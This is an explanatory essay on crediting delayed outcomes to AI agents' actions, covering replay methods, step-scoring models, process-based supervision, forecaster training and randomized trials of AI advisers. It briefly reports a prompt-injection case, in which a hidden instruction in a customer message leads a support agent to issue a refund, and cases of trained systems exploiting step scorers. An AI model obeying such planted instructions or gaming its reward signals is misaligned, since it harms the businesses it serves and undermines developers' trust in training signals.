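Replay means restarting a recorded run from an earlier step with one action changed, to see whether the result changes. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies it to AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps. In Shah's example, a customer sends a support agent a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and sends a confirmation. The refund step does the damage, but the agent made the mistake one step earlier, when it decided to refund the order.

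A developer could ask a language model to read the record and name the faulty step. Shah cites Who&When, a 2025 benchmark on which the best method identified the correct step only about 14% of the time. Models have improved a great deal since then, so they would probably do better now. Even so, reading the record produces only a plausible explanation, which a developer can test by replaying the run.

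Shah reruns the task many times from a chosen step to its end, keeping everything before that step unchanged and letting the model decide the step again. Every later decision is also made again, so a different result may not be due to the chosen step. Suppose the third of five steps is decisive and the agent gets it wrong half the time. Restarting at step 1, 2 or 3 then prevents half of the failures, so the two harmless early steps appear as responsible as the third. Restarting at step 4 or 5 prevents none. Shah therefore attributes the failure to the latest step at which a restart still changes the result. When two steps cause a failure only together, this rule would identify just the later one, so Shah also offers Shapley values.

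In one test with three steps, the run failed only if two of them both went wrong. The method gave those two steps credits of 0.44 and 0.45, and gave the third almost nothing. The total was close to the correct 0.91. These tests are very short and artificial. Shah also excludes real tools with side effects, because restarting a recorded run doesn't bring back money that the agent has already refunded.

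### Checking credit scores against 27,520 replays

Many training methods score individual steps without replaying anything. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026, not the Zhang of the survey cited earlier) checks such scores against replays. The runs came from a small language model in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating a cup and putting it in a cabinet. The failed runs each had about 44 points at which Zhang could have intervened.

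Zhang chose four decisions in each of 43 runs. At each decision, Zhang replayed the recorded action and four alternatives 16 times each, then repeated all of this with fresh random draws, for a total of 27,520 replays. An action's credit was its success rate minus the average success rate of the alternatives.

The two sets of replays should have given the same credits, apart from chance. Their Pearson correlation was 0.736, but their rank correlation was only 0.330. Only 3 of the 172 credits were clearly different from zero. Probably a few large effects produced the high Pearson correlation, and much of the order among the rest was due to chance. The two sets agreed better within single runs, where they ranked 103 of 150 untied pairs in the same order.

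Zhang then compared two common credit scores with the replays. In the first, a larger language model rated each step as good, neutral or bad. These ratings had a typical rank correlation of 0.114 with the replay credits, which is weak but probably real. The second was a form of hindsight credit that measures the probability a model assigns to the action when given the outcome. Its correlation was 0.019, which is indistinguishable from zero. The comparison used only three replays per action, and the resulting noise in the replay credits makes any score look worse than it is.

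A practical test gave a similar result. In 30 failed runs, Zhang used the hindsight score to choose which step to change and replays to choose a better action there. This raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points compared with repeating the original action, but by only 3.3 points compared with picking the step at random (interval −2.1 to 13.3). Trying alternatives clearly helped, but whether the score helps find the right step remains unproven.

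To do the same for one shop's 200 pieces of advice, a developer would have to rerun the shop's year 5 × 16 × 200 = 16,000 times, and most of the credit estimates would still be too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

### Letting a language model assign the credit

Two recent papers report much better results from models that read and judge the record. In *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026) ask the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 which earlier events explain an outcome and how strongly. They divide the reward among those events in proportion to how strongly each explains the outcome, and can then divide each event's share among the events that explain it. In Crafter, a game about gathering materials and making tools, part of the final reward goes to collecting stone, and part of that share goes to making the pickaxe needed to collect it.

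Corcoll and colleagues tested their method on Crafter runs of up to 150, 300, 500 and 1,000 steps. Its advantage grew with run length. At 1,000 steps, it earned about twice as much reward as the best alternative, while ordinary training stayed near random play. In WordCraft, a puzzle about combining items with up to 50 attempts, all methods solved the easy version, but only theirs solved the hard one. They also used explanations to guess what made simulated viewers leave a video app. A rule based on that guess raised the total reward over sessions of up to 30 videos from 3.8 to 6.7.

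They also trained a real streaming service's recommender. The trained system chose the recommendation recorded in the service's logs 3.75 times as often as the untreated version. The comparison used only past logs, so it doesn't show whether users would have stayed longer.

This method is attractive for shops because it needs no replay. But the language model's prior knowledge includes the fact that a stone pickaxe needs stone, and it may include nothing comparable about why a particular shop closed. The shares of the reward can add up to the right total and still be wrong. If the model wrongly identifies the March discount as the cause, the method can assign all the blame for the closure to that advice.

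Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, go further and say that "the last mile of agentic RL is now closed by decision models". A decision model estimates the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. Fan and colleagues give it the record of a run and its outcome, and use it to estimate the probability that each step made progress. They subtract the average for similar steps from each estimate, scale the difference, and add it to the usual training signal. This gives the system something to learn from even when every attempt at a task fails.

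On ALFWorld runs of up to 50 steps, it raised the success rate of a standard training method from 66% to 90%. On WebShop, where an agent searches a simulated online shop and buys a product, the rate rose from 59% to 72%. These large gains came from a small model and took little extra compute. Fan and colleagues didn't train the decision model for either task, but they don't know what data its makers trained it on.

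Zhang found the scores weak, but they help much more here, perhaps partly because the two studies used different scorers and the decision model is better. Training also needs less accuracy than diagnosis, because a score that is often wrong about single steps can still push the policy in the right direction on average, as the policy gradient does. Fan and colleagues' results are strong evidence that the scores help training, but they don't show that the model can find the step that caused a particular failure.

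Untrained agents in WebShop mostly buy the wrong product, so the decision model gave low scores to buying and high scores to searching. Trained on those scores, the agent learned to browse more and buy less. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing purchases only with other purchases. They could check the result because a shopping task ends quickly. An adviser trained on similar scores might learn to keep recommending more market research, and its developer could need a year to find out how that affected the shops.

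### A simulated wholesaler with delayed effects

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) is the study closest to the shop adviser. In its simulation, a language model does the buying for a fruit and vegetable wholesaler over 90 days. Each simulated business sells 18 to 20 products to passing shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers. Every morning the model starts a fresh conversation with only its own notes for memory. It can search the business's records, compare suppliers and place orders. It also decides whether to cover missing stock by buying locally at about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

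The simulation includes several delayed effects. When a shelf is empty, the sales records don't show the customers who left without buying, so demand looks lower than it is. Restaurants that get incomplete deliveries order less in later weeks. After three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short, they cut their orders by two-thirds. Covering every gap with local purchases keeps the restaurants happy but uses up cash needed for future stock.

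Each of six businesses runs under three conditions that look identical to the model on the first day. Restaurants don't react to short deliveries in the normal condition, but they do in the other two. In the third condition, the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from day 21. Bansal and colleagues kept only delayed effects that cost a careless buyer at least 0.25% of revenue in most of the businesses, so the effects are larger than many that a real firm faces.

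They scored 16 leading models on profit over 859 runs. A simple fixed buying rule earned an average of $6,412 per run, and only three models beat it.

| Buyer | Average profit over 90 days |
|---|---|
| Planner with perfect knowledge of the future | $16,923 |
| Script based on expert practice | $10,795 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 |
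| GPT-6 Luna (lowest) | −$8,667 |

Models often worked out the cause without acting on it. Bansal and colleagues examined nine models in 323 runs where restaurants reacted to short deliveries. In 21% of the runs, the model noted that its own shortfalls had reduced the orders, but it also protected all six customers within three days in only 4% of runs. The researchers then replayed the weeks in which two of the models noted that they should restock a product but didn't, this time with the extra orders. Profit rose by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales, which directly measures the value of the missed orders.

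In one run, Gemini 4 Argon identified the cause through its own comparison of protected and unprotected restaurants. It had protected two restaurants from day 2. On day 10, it found that their orders had held steady while orders at the other four had roughly halved, and it protected those four that morning.

#### Training on restarted mornings

Bansal and colleagues then trained a smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B. They took a recorded run by one of the stronger models, restored the business to a morning between day 60 and day 85, and let the smaller model continue from there four times. All four continuations had the same past and the same future luck as the recorded run. A continuation got a reward of 1 if it finished with a higher profit than the recorded run and 0 if it didn't. Training then reinforced its actions according to

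(reward − average reward of the four) / average reward of the four

For example, the recorded run lost $3,632 from one restored morning onward. Two continuations from that morning lost less ($2,725 and $2,883) and got +1, while two lost slightly more ($3,725 and $3,737) and got −1. The two that lost less ordered more stock in the first three days and left fewer restaurants short.

Comparing continuations from the same restored morning removes noise, because nothing that happened before that morning can affect the comparison. The signal still doesn't show which of a continuation's orders helped, since every action in it gets the same credit. In half of the 16 groups, all four continuations won or all four lost, so there was nothing to learn. The training was also very short, with only 64 continuations, each covering between 5 and 30 days instead of the full 90.

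Some simpler reward signals failed. Rewarding good restocking of onions on single mornings raised the restocking score but lowered profit over the 90 days, because the model ordered too much and did not account for storage, delivery fees and cash. Rewarding dollar profit failed because a run that broke down counted as a $65,000 loss, so any run that finished looked excellent by comparison, even if it had done badly.

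The test used a sixth business, not used in training, with 12 runs before training and 12 after. The average loss fell from $5,984 to $4,495, an improvement of $1,489 with a standard error of $1,133, so it could easily be chance. But the trained model behaved more consistently. It withdrew protection from customers an average of once per run instead of 5.8 times, and the number of runs that lost more than $10,000 fell from three to one.

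The model still lost money because it protected every customer while keeping too little stock. It spent $11,868 per run on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra, though in most cases it could have bought the goods from a wholesaler on credit. Unlike the other models, it also had rules drawn from the other businesses, which the researchers had written into its instructions. The study shows that a restartable business can provide a usable training signal for delayed effects, but there is still little evidence that the lesson carries over to new businesses. Even the sixth business, though a new case, followed the same programmed rules as the other five.

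### A real shop's year can't be restarted

The developer of the shop adviser can restore the saved conversation from March and generate the reply 100 times. This would show whether the owner's wording, an old note or a faulty calculation led to the discount advice. That helps find mistakes inside the system, but it doesn't show what would have happened to the shop with different advice, because the recording doesn't include the customers, the landlord or the rival across the street.

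The developer needs a simulator to replay the shop itself, and the credit is only as accurate as the simulator's rules. Suppose customers who see a sale in March learn to wait for the next one, so that discounting lowers survival by 2 percentage points. A simulator that leaves this out might show a gain of 2 points instead. Running it 16,000 times would give a very precise estimate but would not correct this error. Bansal and colleagues avoid this problem because they wrote the rules of their wholesaler, so their replays are correct within that world.

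Methods that don't restart anything have the same dependence, though it is harder to see. A language model's explanation of a closure depends on the model's assumptions about how shops fail. A value estimate depends on patterns in past records, which may reflect the owner's diligence rather than the advice. Hindsight credit requires the weakest assumptions if the adviser drew its advice at random and the developer logged the probabilities, but it then needs about as many shops as a randomized trial.

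Developers can test parts of a simulator without waiting a year. One experiment can show within weeks whether customers who have seen one sale wait for the next before buying, and another can show whether owners follow advice to borrow. But correct parts can still give a wrong total if they interact in ways nobody tested, as the discount and the loan did.

A stronger test is to use the simulator to predict the effect of one kind of advice, then compare the prediction with the result of a year-long randomized trial. For an effect of 2 points, the trial requires about 12,500 shops. If the predictions match the trial results for several very different kinds of advice, the developer has some reason to trust the simulator on untested kinds, at least until the market or the adviser changes substantially.

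## The view that actions should be judged when they are taken

Even a good simulator has to pass a trial in which the developer counts how many shops close. Some researchers argue that the developer can skip this count. In their view, a competent judge, either a person or another AI model, could read the March conversation in March and decide whether the discount advice was sound, given the shop's stock, cash and rent due that month. That judgment would not change if the shop closed in December, so nobody would have to work out how much each of 200 pieces of advice contributed to the closure.

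One argument for this view is that judging actions by their outcomes rewards luck. Someone who bets the rent money on a horse and wins has still made a bad decision. A judge who considers only what the bettor knew beforehand will call the bet bad immediately, whereas a method that learns from results needs many such bets before the losses outweigh the win.

### Reading the code or running it

Feedback on an AI system is process-based if it assesses the system's reasoning and plan, and outcome-based if it depends on what happens when somebody carries out the plan. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an essay in favor of process-based training, describes a spectrum between the two and credits the ideas mainly to the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Jon Uesato.

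In a 2022 reply to Barak and Edelman, Christiano gave the example of a business that wants an AI to write good code. With process-based feedback, someone reads the code, has the AI explain its decisions and evaluates the work without running it. With outcome-based feedback, the business runs the code, monitors the computing resources it uses and sees what users say in the first hour.

Christiano admitted that process-based feedback may handicap the AI, though it isn't clear by how much. Running an engineer's code is a very useful way to evaluate it, and this matters more as engineers get better, because evaluators are then less able to assess their decisions on paper. An AI that advises shops could be handicapped in the same way. It might correctly work out that one café would earn more by closing at noon, but a judge who has never heard of this working may mark the advice down, and training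 would then remove a good idea along with the bad ones.

But the outcomes in Christiano's example arrive within an hour, so the handicap is a reason to let the judge run quick tests, not to wait a year. Barak and Edelman note that a bridge has to stay stable for a long time, but engineers can test its stability before anyone builds it. In the discussion with Christiano, Barak added that an engineer can defend a change by predicting how much faster it will make the website, which managers can check without understanding the code. There is no such test for a strategy that depends on how competitors will respond and how the firm will respond to them. Advice to shops often has both kinds of consequence. The adviser can learn within a week how many coats a discount sells, but not whether customers will now wait for the next sale.

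One version of process-based training is called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", according to *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*. The system learns to win approval for its current action and gets no reward for later results, while the judge considers the distant consequences before approving. This removes the need to credit late outcomes in training, but it requires a judge who can foresee them.

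### How people manage projects that take years

Blake Richards, a neuroscience and computer science researcher at McGill University, asked in an interview how a learner can connect an action to an outcome a month later. In the discussion under *Blake Richards on why he is skeptical of existential risk*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah agreed that reinforcement learning mostly couldn't do this from scratch, but doubted that powerful AI needs it. He suggested that people or other AI systems could say which actions were useful, or supervise the system's reasoning instead of its results. A model trained to predict text or other data might also learn to plan if the task is hard enough. Shah added that humans don't make long-term plans by trial and error either.

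Supporters of this view argue that nobody practices on thousands of ten-year projects before building a railway. If people could learn only from late outcomes, no founder could decide to build a billion-dollar company and succeed. People rely mostly on thinking about the design and correcting it over days or weeks. Language models may be able to do the same, since they learn a good deal about how events unfold over years even though they train only on predicting the next word.

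Supporters also think that skill at shorter tasks will carry over to longer ones, because a training method that works from a second to a month has already covered most of the range. A month is about 2.6 million times as long as a second, while two years is only 24 times as long as a month. Opponents answer that a longer task is often a different kind of task. Making money in 100 minutes means trading, but doing so over a year may mean developing a product. An adviser that is good at selling off a shop's coats by Friday may be poor at judging when the shop should borrow.

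The human case shows that someone can act competently over years without first seeing many late outcomes of their own, but other people may still have had to learn from such outcomes. A founder has read about other firms' failures, follows accounting rules that past bankruptcies helped to shape, and borrows from a bank with records of thousands of loans. Successful founders also get more attention than failed ones, which makes founders' judgment look better than it is. Reading about business may not be enough. The 16 leading models that ran Bansal and colleagues' simulated wholesaler had presumably all been trained on plenty of text about retail, but only three earned more than a simple buying rule.

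### Where the judge's knowledge comes from

Critics of this view reply that a judge can't know whether discounting is wise unless someone has observed what it leads to. The judge then faces the attribution problem instead of the system. A consultant who has watched 40 shops over the years also saw roadworks, bankrupt suppliers and struggling owners who asked for more help, and may have drawn the wrong lesson. Christiano made a related point, that laypeople get good results from senior engineers because trust has built up over long periods, not because laypeople could settle a technical argument between two engineers. That trust presumably depends on how the engineers' earlier work turned out.

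The best-known success of process-based feedback avoids this problem because it comes from mathematics. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes a 2023 study in which a model trained with feedback on each step solved 78% of a set of competition problems, well ahead of a model trained only on final answers. Logic determines whether a step in a proof is valid, whatever happens next. According to *FindTheFlaws*, whether the method works as well in medicine or law is an open question. Even in reasoning tasks, the model that judges each step is often trained on outcomes. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) notes that human labels are expensive, so developers now generate step-by-step labels automatically from outcome signals.

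Some mistakes in shop advice can be caught on the day, like mistakes in a proof. A judge doesn't need to know anything about how shops fail to see that the adviser added up the rent wrongly, invented a supplier or forgot that the lease ends in June. But even a careful reading of the conversation won't show whether a 30% discount will do more harm than good.

The mathematics makes the trade-off precise. Chai, Liao and colleagues prove a result about it in a paper on training forecasters, *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026). Suppose the judge is calibrated, meaning that its score for each step equals the average final result to be expected from there. Replacing the final result with the judge's score then leaves the average training push unchanged and reduces its variance by

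E[ ‖z‖² × Var(R | everything up to the end of the step) ]

where z is the gradient of the step's log-probability and R is the final result. The judge removes the noise from everything that happens later.

In the earlier example, the adviser recommends discounting the coats with probability 0.3, and discounting lowers survival from 80% to 78%. Average survival is therefore 79.4%. With a perfect judge, a shop told to discount gives a push of (0.78 − 0.794) × 0.7 = −0.0098, and a shop told to hold gives (0.80 − 0.794) × (−0.3) = −0.0018. Both make discounting less likely, and the average push across shops is −0.0042, the same as with real outcomes. With real outcomes, though, a single closed shop gave a push of −0.56, nearly all of it noise. If the judge wrongly estimates that discounting raises survival to 82%, the pushes become +0.0098 and +0.0018, so every shop moves the adviser in the wrong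 direction. Adding more shops doesn't help, because the judge makes the same mistake about all of them.

A judge can therefore replace a trial only if its errors are small compared with the effects. If 80% of shops survive, a trial that divides n shops evenly between two kinds of advice has a standard error of about 0.8/√n. A judge whose estimates are typically off by 2 percentage points is about as accurate as a trial with (0.8 / 0.02)² = 1,600 shops. That accuracy would be valuable for a decision about borrowing. For routine advice that changes survival by 0.02 percentage points, the judge's errors would need to be about that small, which would match the accuracy of a trial with 16 million shops. It is hard to see how anyone could have learned to judge so finely.

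Outcomes are the obvious way to find out whether the judge is wrong. *VeriGate* (2026) describes rewards for final answers as sparse but reliable when the check is trustworthy. It warns that models that score individual steps can be biased or miscalibrated, and that the system being trained can learn to exploit them. A developer can feed failures discovered late back into training, but someone still has to decide which action was at fault.

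### Learning from events that resolve

Developers can train a model on late outcomes without dividing credit for them among actions by having the model forecast them. If a model puts the chance of a court ruling for the plaintiff at 70%, the ruling may be weeks away, but the forecast normally has no effect on it, so the developer only has to compare the two. A model trained this way and then used to judge actions would at least be better at predicting which situations tend to end badly.

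In *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained a language model with 32 billion parameters on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about politics, economics and companies. They generated each question from news published before a cutoff date, and the answer came days or weeks after that date. The model saw only the earlier news. A separate model with access to later news determined what had happened, and the researchers discarded questions that it couldn't settle with confidence. For each question the model produced four forecasts, and each received the reward

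y × log(p) + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Training then reinforced the reasoning behind forecasts that did better than the average of the four.

If two of the forecasts are 70% and 40% and the event happens, they score −0.36 and −0.92, so training favors the first. One event is weak evidence of which forecast was better, since an event with a 70% chance fails to happen 30% of the time. But the rule is strictly proper, which means that honest probabilities score best on average over many events. If the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% averages −0.61 and a forecast of 90% averages −0.76.

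The researchers tested the model on 293 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Training improved the model's score from 0.247 to 0.179, while a model seven times as large without this training scored 0.211. Training also halved the gap between the model's stated probabilities and the actual frequencies.

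These events had already happened, so nobody had to wait for them. *OpenForecaster* explains that a language model has information about the world only up to the end of its training data, so everything after that date can serve as its future. *FutureWorld* (2026) instead uses events whose outcomes are still unknown and rewards the model once they are known. Training ran for eight consecutive days and improved the model's predictions.

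The details of the reward matter because individual outcomes are noisy. A common training method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same question and divides their rewards by the spread of those rewards. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with large groups of forecasts, training then pushes the model towards a probability proportional to q/σ for each outcome, where q is the outcome's true probability and σ is the spread of the forecasts' scores if that outcome occurs. Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the model's forecasts cluster around 80%. Under the Brier score, small differences between the forecasts change their scores four times as much if the event doesn't happen as if it does. The target is then 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2/4), or about 94%. This fits an earlier result in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues,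 2025), where 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90% with the division, compared with 7.9% without it.

Some forecasting questions leave a model little to learn. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search the web and forecast events 7 to 90 days ahead, using 2,113 questions that a prediction market had not yet settled. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and it slightly outperformed four larger models. But its Brier score was 0.254, no better than always predicting 50%, while the market's prices scored a better 0.189.

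The problem of dividing credit among actions also returns when one forecast can influence another. In *AlphaBet*, the model revisits each event on several dates, so 1,028 events provide 3,965 training tasks. In one version, the model keeps a notebook between dates. A careless note in the first week can worsen a forecast in the fourth, but the training rewards each forecast separately and doesn't attribute any of the later score to the note. Ye and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

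### Forecasters trained without seeing the results

Forecasts resolve quickly, so they can also test the view that late outcomes are unnecessary. Chai and colleagues trained a forecasting model entirely on scores from another language model that had no access to the outcomes. The forecasting model researches a question in stages and writes a summary after each one. The other model then scores the stage, checking, for example, whether the searches were relevant, the sources reliable and the changes in probability justified. A stage that contains an invented fact gets −1 regardless of its other qualities.

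This training improved the Brier score from 0.192 to 0.151 on 229 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark. On 126 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, it improved the score from 0.162 to 0.147, close to the market's 0.134. A second training algorithm produced smaller gains, to 0.176 and 0.160. When the judge forecast the same Polymarket questions with a simpler setup, it scored 0.174, worse than the trained system. A system can therefore become better than its judge at the task, which makes Christiano's handicap look less severe, at least for this kind of work.

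These results are encouraging, but the main comparisons are with untrained and larger models, not with the same model trained on outcomes, so it is unclear which kind of feedback improves a model more. The judge's standards also probably depend partly on outcomes, since much of what people know about good forecasting comes from checking old forecasts against events.

Chai and colleagues also examined 150 runs by leading models on 30 live questions, and found that runs with reasoning errors predicted the right outcome about as often as runs without them. They conclude that outcomes can't reveal bad reasoning. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, similarly warn that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to rationalize it. But Chai and colleagues' finding could also mean that the errors the reviewers flagged did little harm. Thirty questions are too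 few to tell, and a larger study would have to use outcomes to find out.

### A good forecast and the wrong advice

A forecaster can predict outcomes accurately and still be wrong about an action's effect. A forecaster trained on the adviser's records learns E[Y | A = a], the survival rate of shops that received advice a, but the adviser needs E[Y(a)], the survival rate if all shops received it. The two are equal if the advice is assigned at random, but confounding can make them very different.

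In the earlier loan example, a forecaster that isn't given the shops' cash balances will learn that, among shops that held their prices, about 67% of those told to borrow survive, compared with about 87% of the rest. Both forecasts will be well calibrated, but an adviser that chose the option with the higher forecast would stop recommending loans, even though they help the shops that are short of cash. More training would only bring the forecasts closer to 67% and 87%. Giving the forecaster the cash balances fixes the error in this example, but any other hidden difference between the shops can cause it too.

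Better scoring can't solve the problem, because judging an action by its outcome requires knowing what would have happened without it. No later news report will show whether a shop that borrowed would have survived without the loan. Forecasts can also do harm when people act on them. If a bank reads that a shop will probably fail and withdraws the shop's overdraft, the forecast helps cause the closure and is then scored as accurate.

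A forecaster could learn about effects from questions about randomized trials, such as whether shops assigned to get discount advice will survive more often than the control group. Those questions resolve, and their answers are free of confounding. But each one needs a finished trial, and a trial of survival over a year takes a year to run, so these questions would be slower to collect than the 5,120 that *Future-as-Label* drew from ordinary news.

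## Whether trials of AI systems can reach outcomes months or years away

Completed trials with late outcomes are rare for AI systems, especially those that give advice. The few that exist help test the skeptics' view against the case for randomized deployment. Skeptics would expect a trial that waits a year or more to usually end with an uncertainty interval too wide to be useful, while supporters of randomized deployment would expect a large enough trial to distinguish a good system from a useless one.

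### Two years of Swedish mammograms

In ordinary Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading supported by AI. The software gave each examination a score from 1 to 10 and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

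The late outcome was interval cancer, meaning breast cancer that screening didn't find and that appears before the next screening or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers aimed to show that the AI workflow was at most 20% worse, and they did, because the upper end of the interval is 18% worse. The trial doesn't show that the AI prevented any interval cancers, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* states that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%.

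The results at screening were much clearer. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. By the sample-size formula used earlier, detecting that difference takes about 46,000 women per group, and MASAI had about 53,000. Detecting a true fall in interval cancers from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 would take about 590,000 per group, because interval cancers are a third as common as cancers found at screening and the difference between the groups is much smaller. The delay adds little to the number of women needed, since the researchers had to exclude only 19 from the analysis.

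### A year in hospitals, two weeks in clinics

A Chinese trial did detect an effect after a year. Zhang, Ding, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality*, randomly assigned 38 hospitals to use a decision-support system for stroke patients and 39 to continue usual care, and enrolled 21,603 patients. Within 12 months, 4.0% of patients in the hospitals with the system had another stroke or a heart attack, or died of vascular causes, compared with 5.5% in the other hospitals. The hazard ratio, which compares event rates over time, was 0.73 (0.56 to 0.95). Two-thirds of the difference had appeared within three months.

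The groups didn't differ significantly in disability or in deaths from all causes. An earlier conference report, NeuroNews' *AI-based clinical decision support system reduces new vascular events and mortality* (2025), gave a 23% lower hazard of death (p < 0.001). The later analysis may have adjusted more fully for similarities among patients at the same hospital. Those similarities limit the precision of a trial with 77 hospitals, however many patients they treat.

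Mathioudakis, Lalani, Abusamaan and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, randomly referred 368 American adults with prediabetes to a program run by an AI app or to one run by human coaches. They also measured outcomes after a year, when 31.7% of the AI group and 31.9% of the human group had met targets based on weight, blood sugar and exercise. The AI program could plausibly be up to 8.2 percentage points worse, within the 15 points the researchers had decided to tolerate.

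Trials of language models have stopped much sooner. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without a language model that checked their notes. Among 9,691 enrolled patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% with the model and 2.0% without it. Adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the uncertainty interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Even a precise result at 14 days would miss much of the value of some advice, such as pointing out overlooked high blood pressure that might otherwise lead to a stroke ten years later.

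Other researchers judge the advice without waiting to see how the patient's health changes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026), Abaluck, Pless and colleagues had physicians at two Nigerian clinics examine the same patients and assess care plans made with and without a language model. They also used laboratory tests. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots in Chronic Disease Care*, a review of chatbot studies, reports benefits mostly in patients' knowledge and self-management. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a five-day "longitudinal" trial of relationship advice.

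The lack of late results doesn't yet prove the skeptics right. The MASAI trial took nearly five years from assigning the first woman to publishing its results on interval cancers, and language models have been giving this kind of advice for less time than that.

### AI advice to 640 Kenyan businesses

The trial closest to the shop adviser also ended early. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, studied 640 small-business owners in Kenya. A randomly chosen half got an adviser built on the language model GPT-4, which answered each question over WhatsApp with three to five suggestions. The others got standard business guides, which people rarely read. The owners reported their revenue and profits in four surveys over the next two months, and the researchers combined these into one index.

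On average, access to the adviser raised the index by 0.05 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.16. In the shop example, a very good adviser has an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. A trial this precise would miss an effect of that size more than half the time, and its result is compatible with both a useless adviser and a very good one.

The researchers had planned in advance to analyze weaker and stronger businesses separately. For owners who started below the median, the adviser lowered the index by 0.09 (an interval from −0.15 to −0.03), equivalent to a drop of nearly 10% in revenue or profit. For those above the median, it raised the index by 0.19 (−0.02 to 0.38), or about 15%. Chance does not easily explain the difference between the two effects. The losses among weaker businesses matter for survival because these businesses are presumably closest to failing, but two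 months is too short to count many closures.

The estimated effects hardly changed between the 2024 and published versions of the study by Otis and colleagues, but the explanation for why the weaker owners did worse did change. In the 2024 version, the researchers concluded that these owners had asked for help with harder problems. In the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the gap appears to come from which suggestions the owners chose to carry out, rather than from their questions or the advice they received.

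Discounting is one possible cause of the weaker owners' lower earnings. In the appendix, Otis and colleagues report that 41% of weaker owners without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising when describing changes to their business. Access to the adviser raised this by about 12 percentage points among weaker owners but produced no detectable change among stronger ones. The trial shows that the adviser made weaker owners discount or advertise more and that it lowered their earnings. It doesn't show that the extra discounting or advertising caused the lower earnings, because the adviser may have changed other things too.

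### What can take the credit

In each of these trials, the credit belongs to whatever the researchers assigned at random.

| Trial | What chance decided | Latest outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, Sweden | How radiologists and software read each woman's images | 2 years |
| Stroke, China | Whether a hospital got the whole support system | 12 months |
| Diabetes prevention, US | Which program a patient was referred to | 12 months |
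| Clinics, Kenya | Whether a clinician had the language model | 14 days |
| Small businesses, Kenya | Whether an owner got the adviser or the guides | 2 months |

MASAI comes closest to attributing outcomes to a single AI decision, because the software scored each examination once. But that score determined how many radiologists read the images, and the software also helped them find suspicious areas. The trial therefore measured the effect of the whole workflow, including the radiologists, and the same software might do better or worse with a different rule for assigning radiologists.

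In the diabetes trial, 93% of the people referred to the AI program started it, compared with 83% of those referred to human coaches. The program may have coached people less well but made up for it by being easier to start. The trial can't separate these two effects because it measured the effect of being referred. In the Kenyan clinics, a panel of experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious warnings and judged about 92% safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 20%. A weak overall effect could therefore be due to how clinicians used the advice as much as to its quality.

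The stroke system combined tools that found lesions on brain scans, classified the cause of the stroke and recommended treatments to prevent another. Hospitals using it delivered 91.4% of the recommended steps in care, compared with 89.8% without it, or about one extra step for every eight patients. They also had about one fewer vascular event for every 67 patients. If the extra steps explained the whole reduction in events, about eight of them would have prevented one event, making them extraordinarily effective. Better choices among treatments, differences between the hospitals or chance probably explain part of the result.

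Otis and colleagues came closest to tracing the effects of particular advice. Their adviser knew only what each owner wrote, so when owners sent the same question, differences between the answers couldn't reflect anything hidden about their businesses. With the words of the questions held fixed, a word that appeared in the advice was 2.8 percentage points more likely (2.3 to 3.3) to appear in the owner's later account of changes to the business. This suggests that particular advice changed what owners did, but it doesn't show which advice changed their profits. Only 322 owners had the adviser, and the typical user received about 15 suggestions, which is far too little data to show that. Trials that randomize single prompts, such as HeartSteps, can in principle show which prompts affect later outcomes, but HeartSteps lasted only six weeks.

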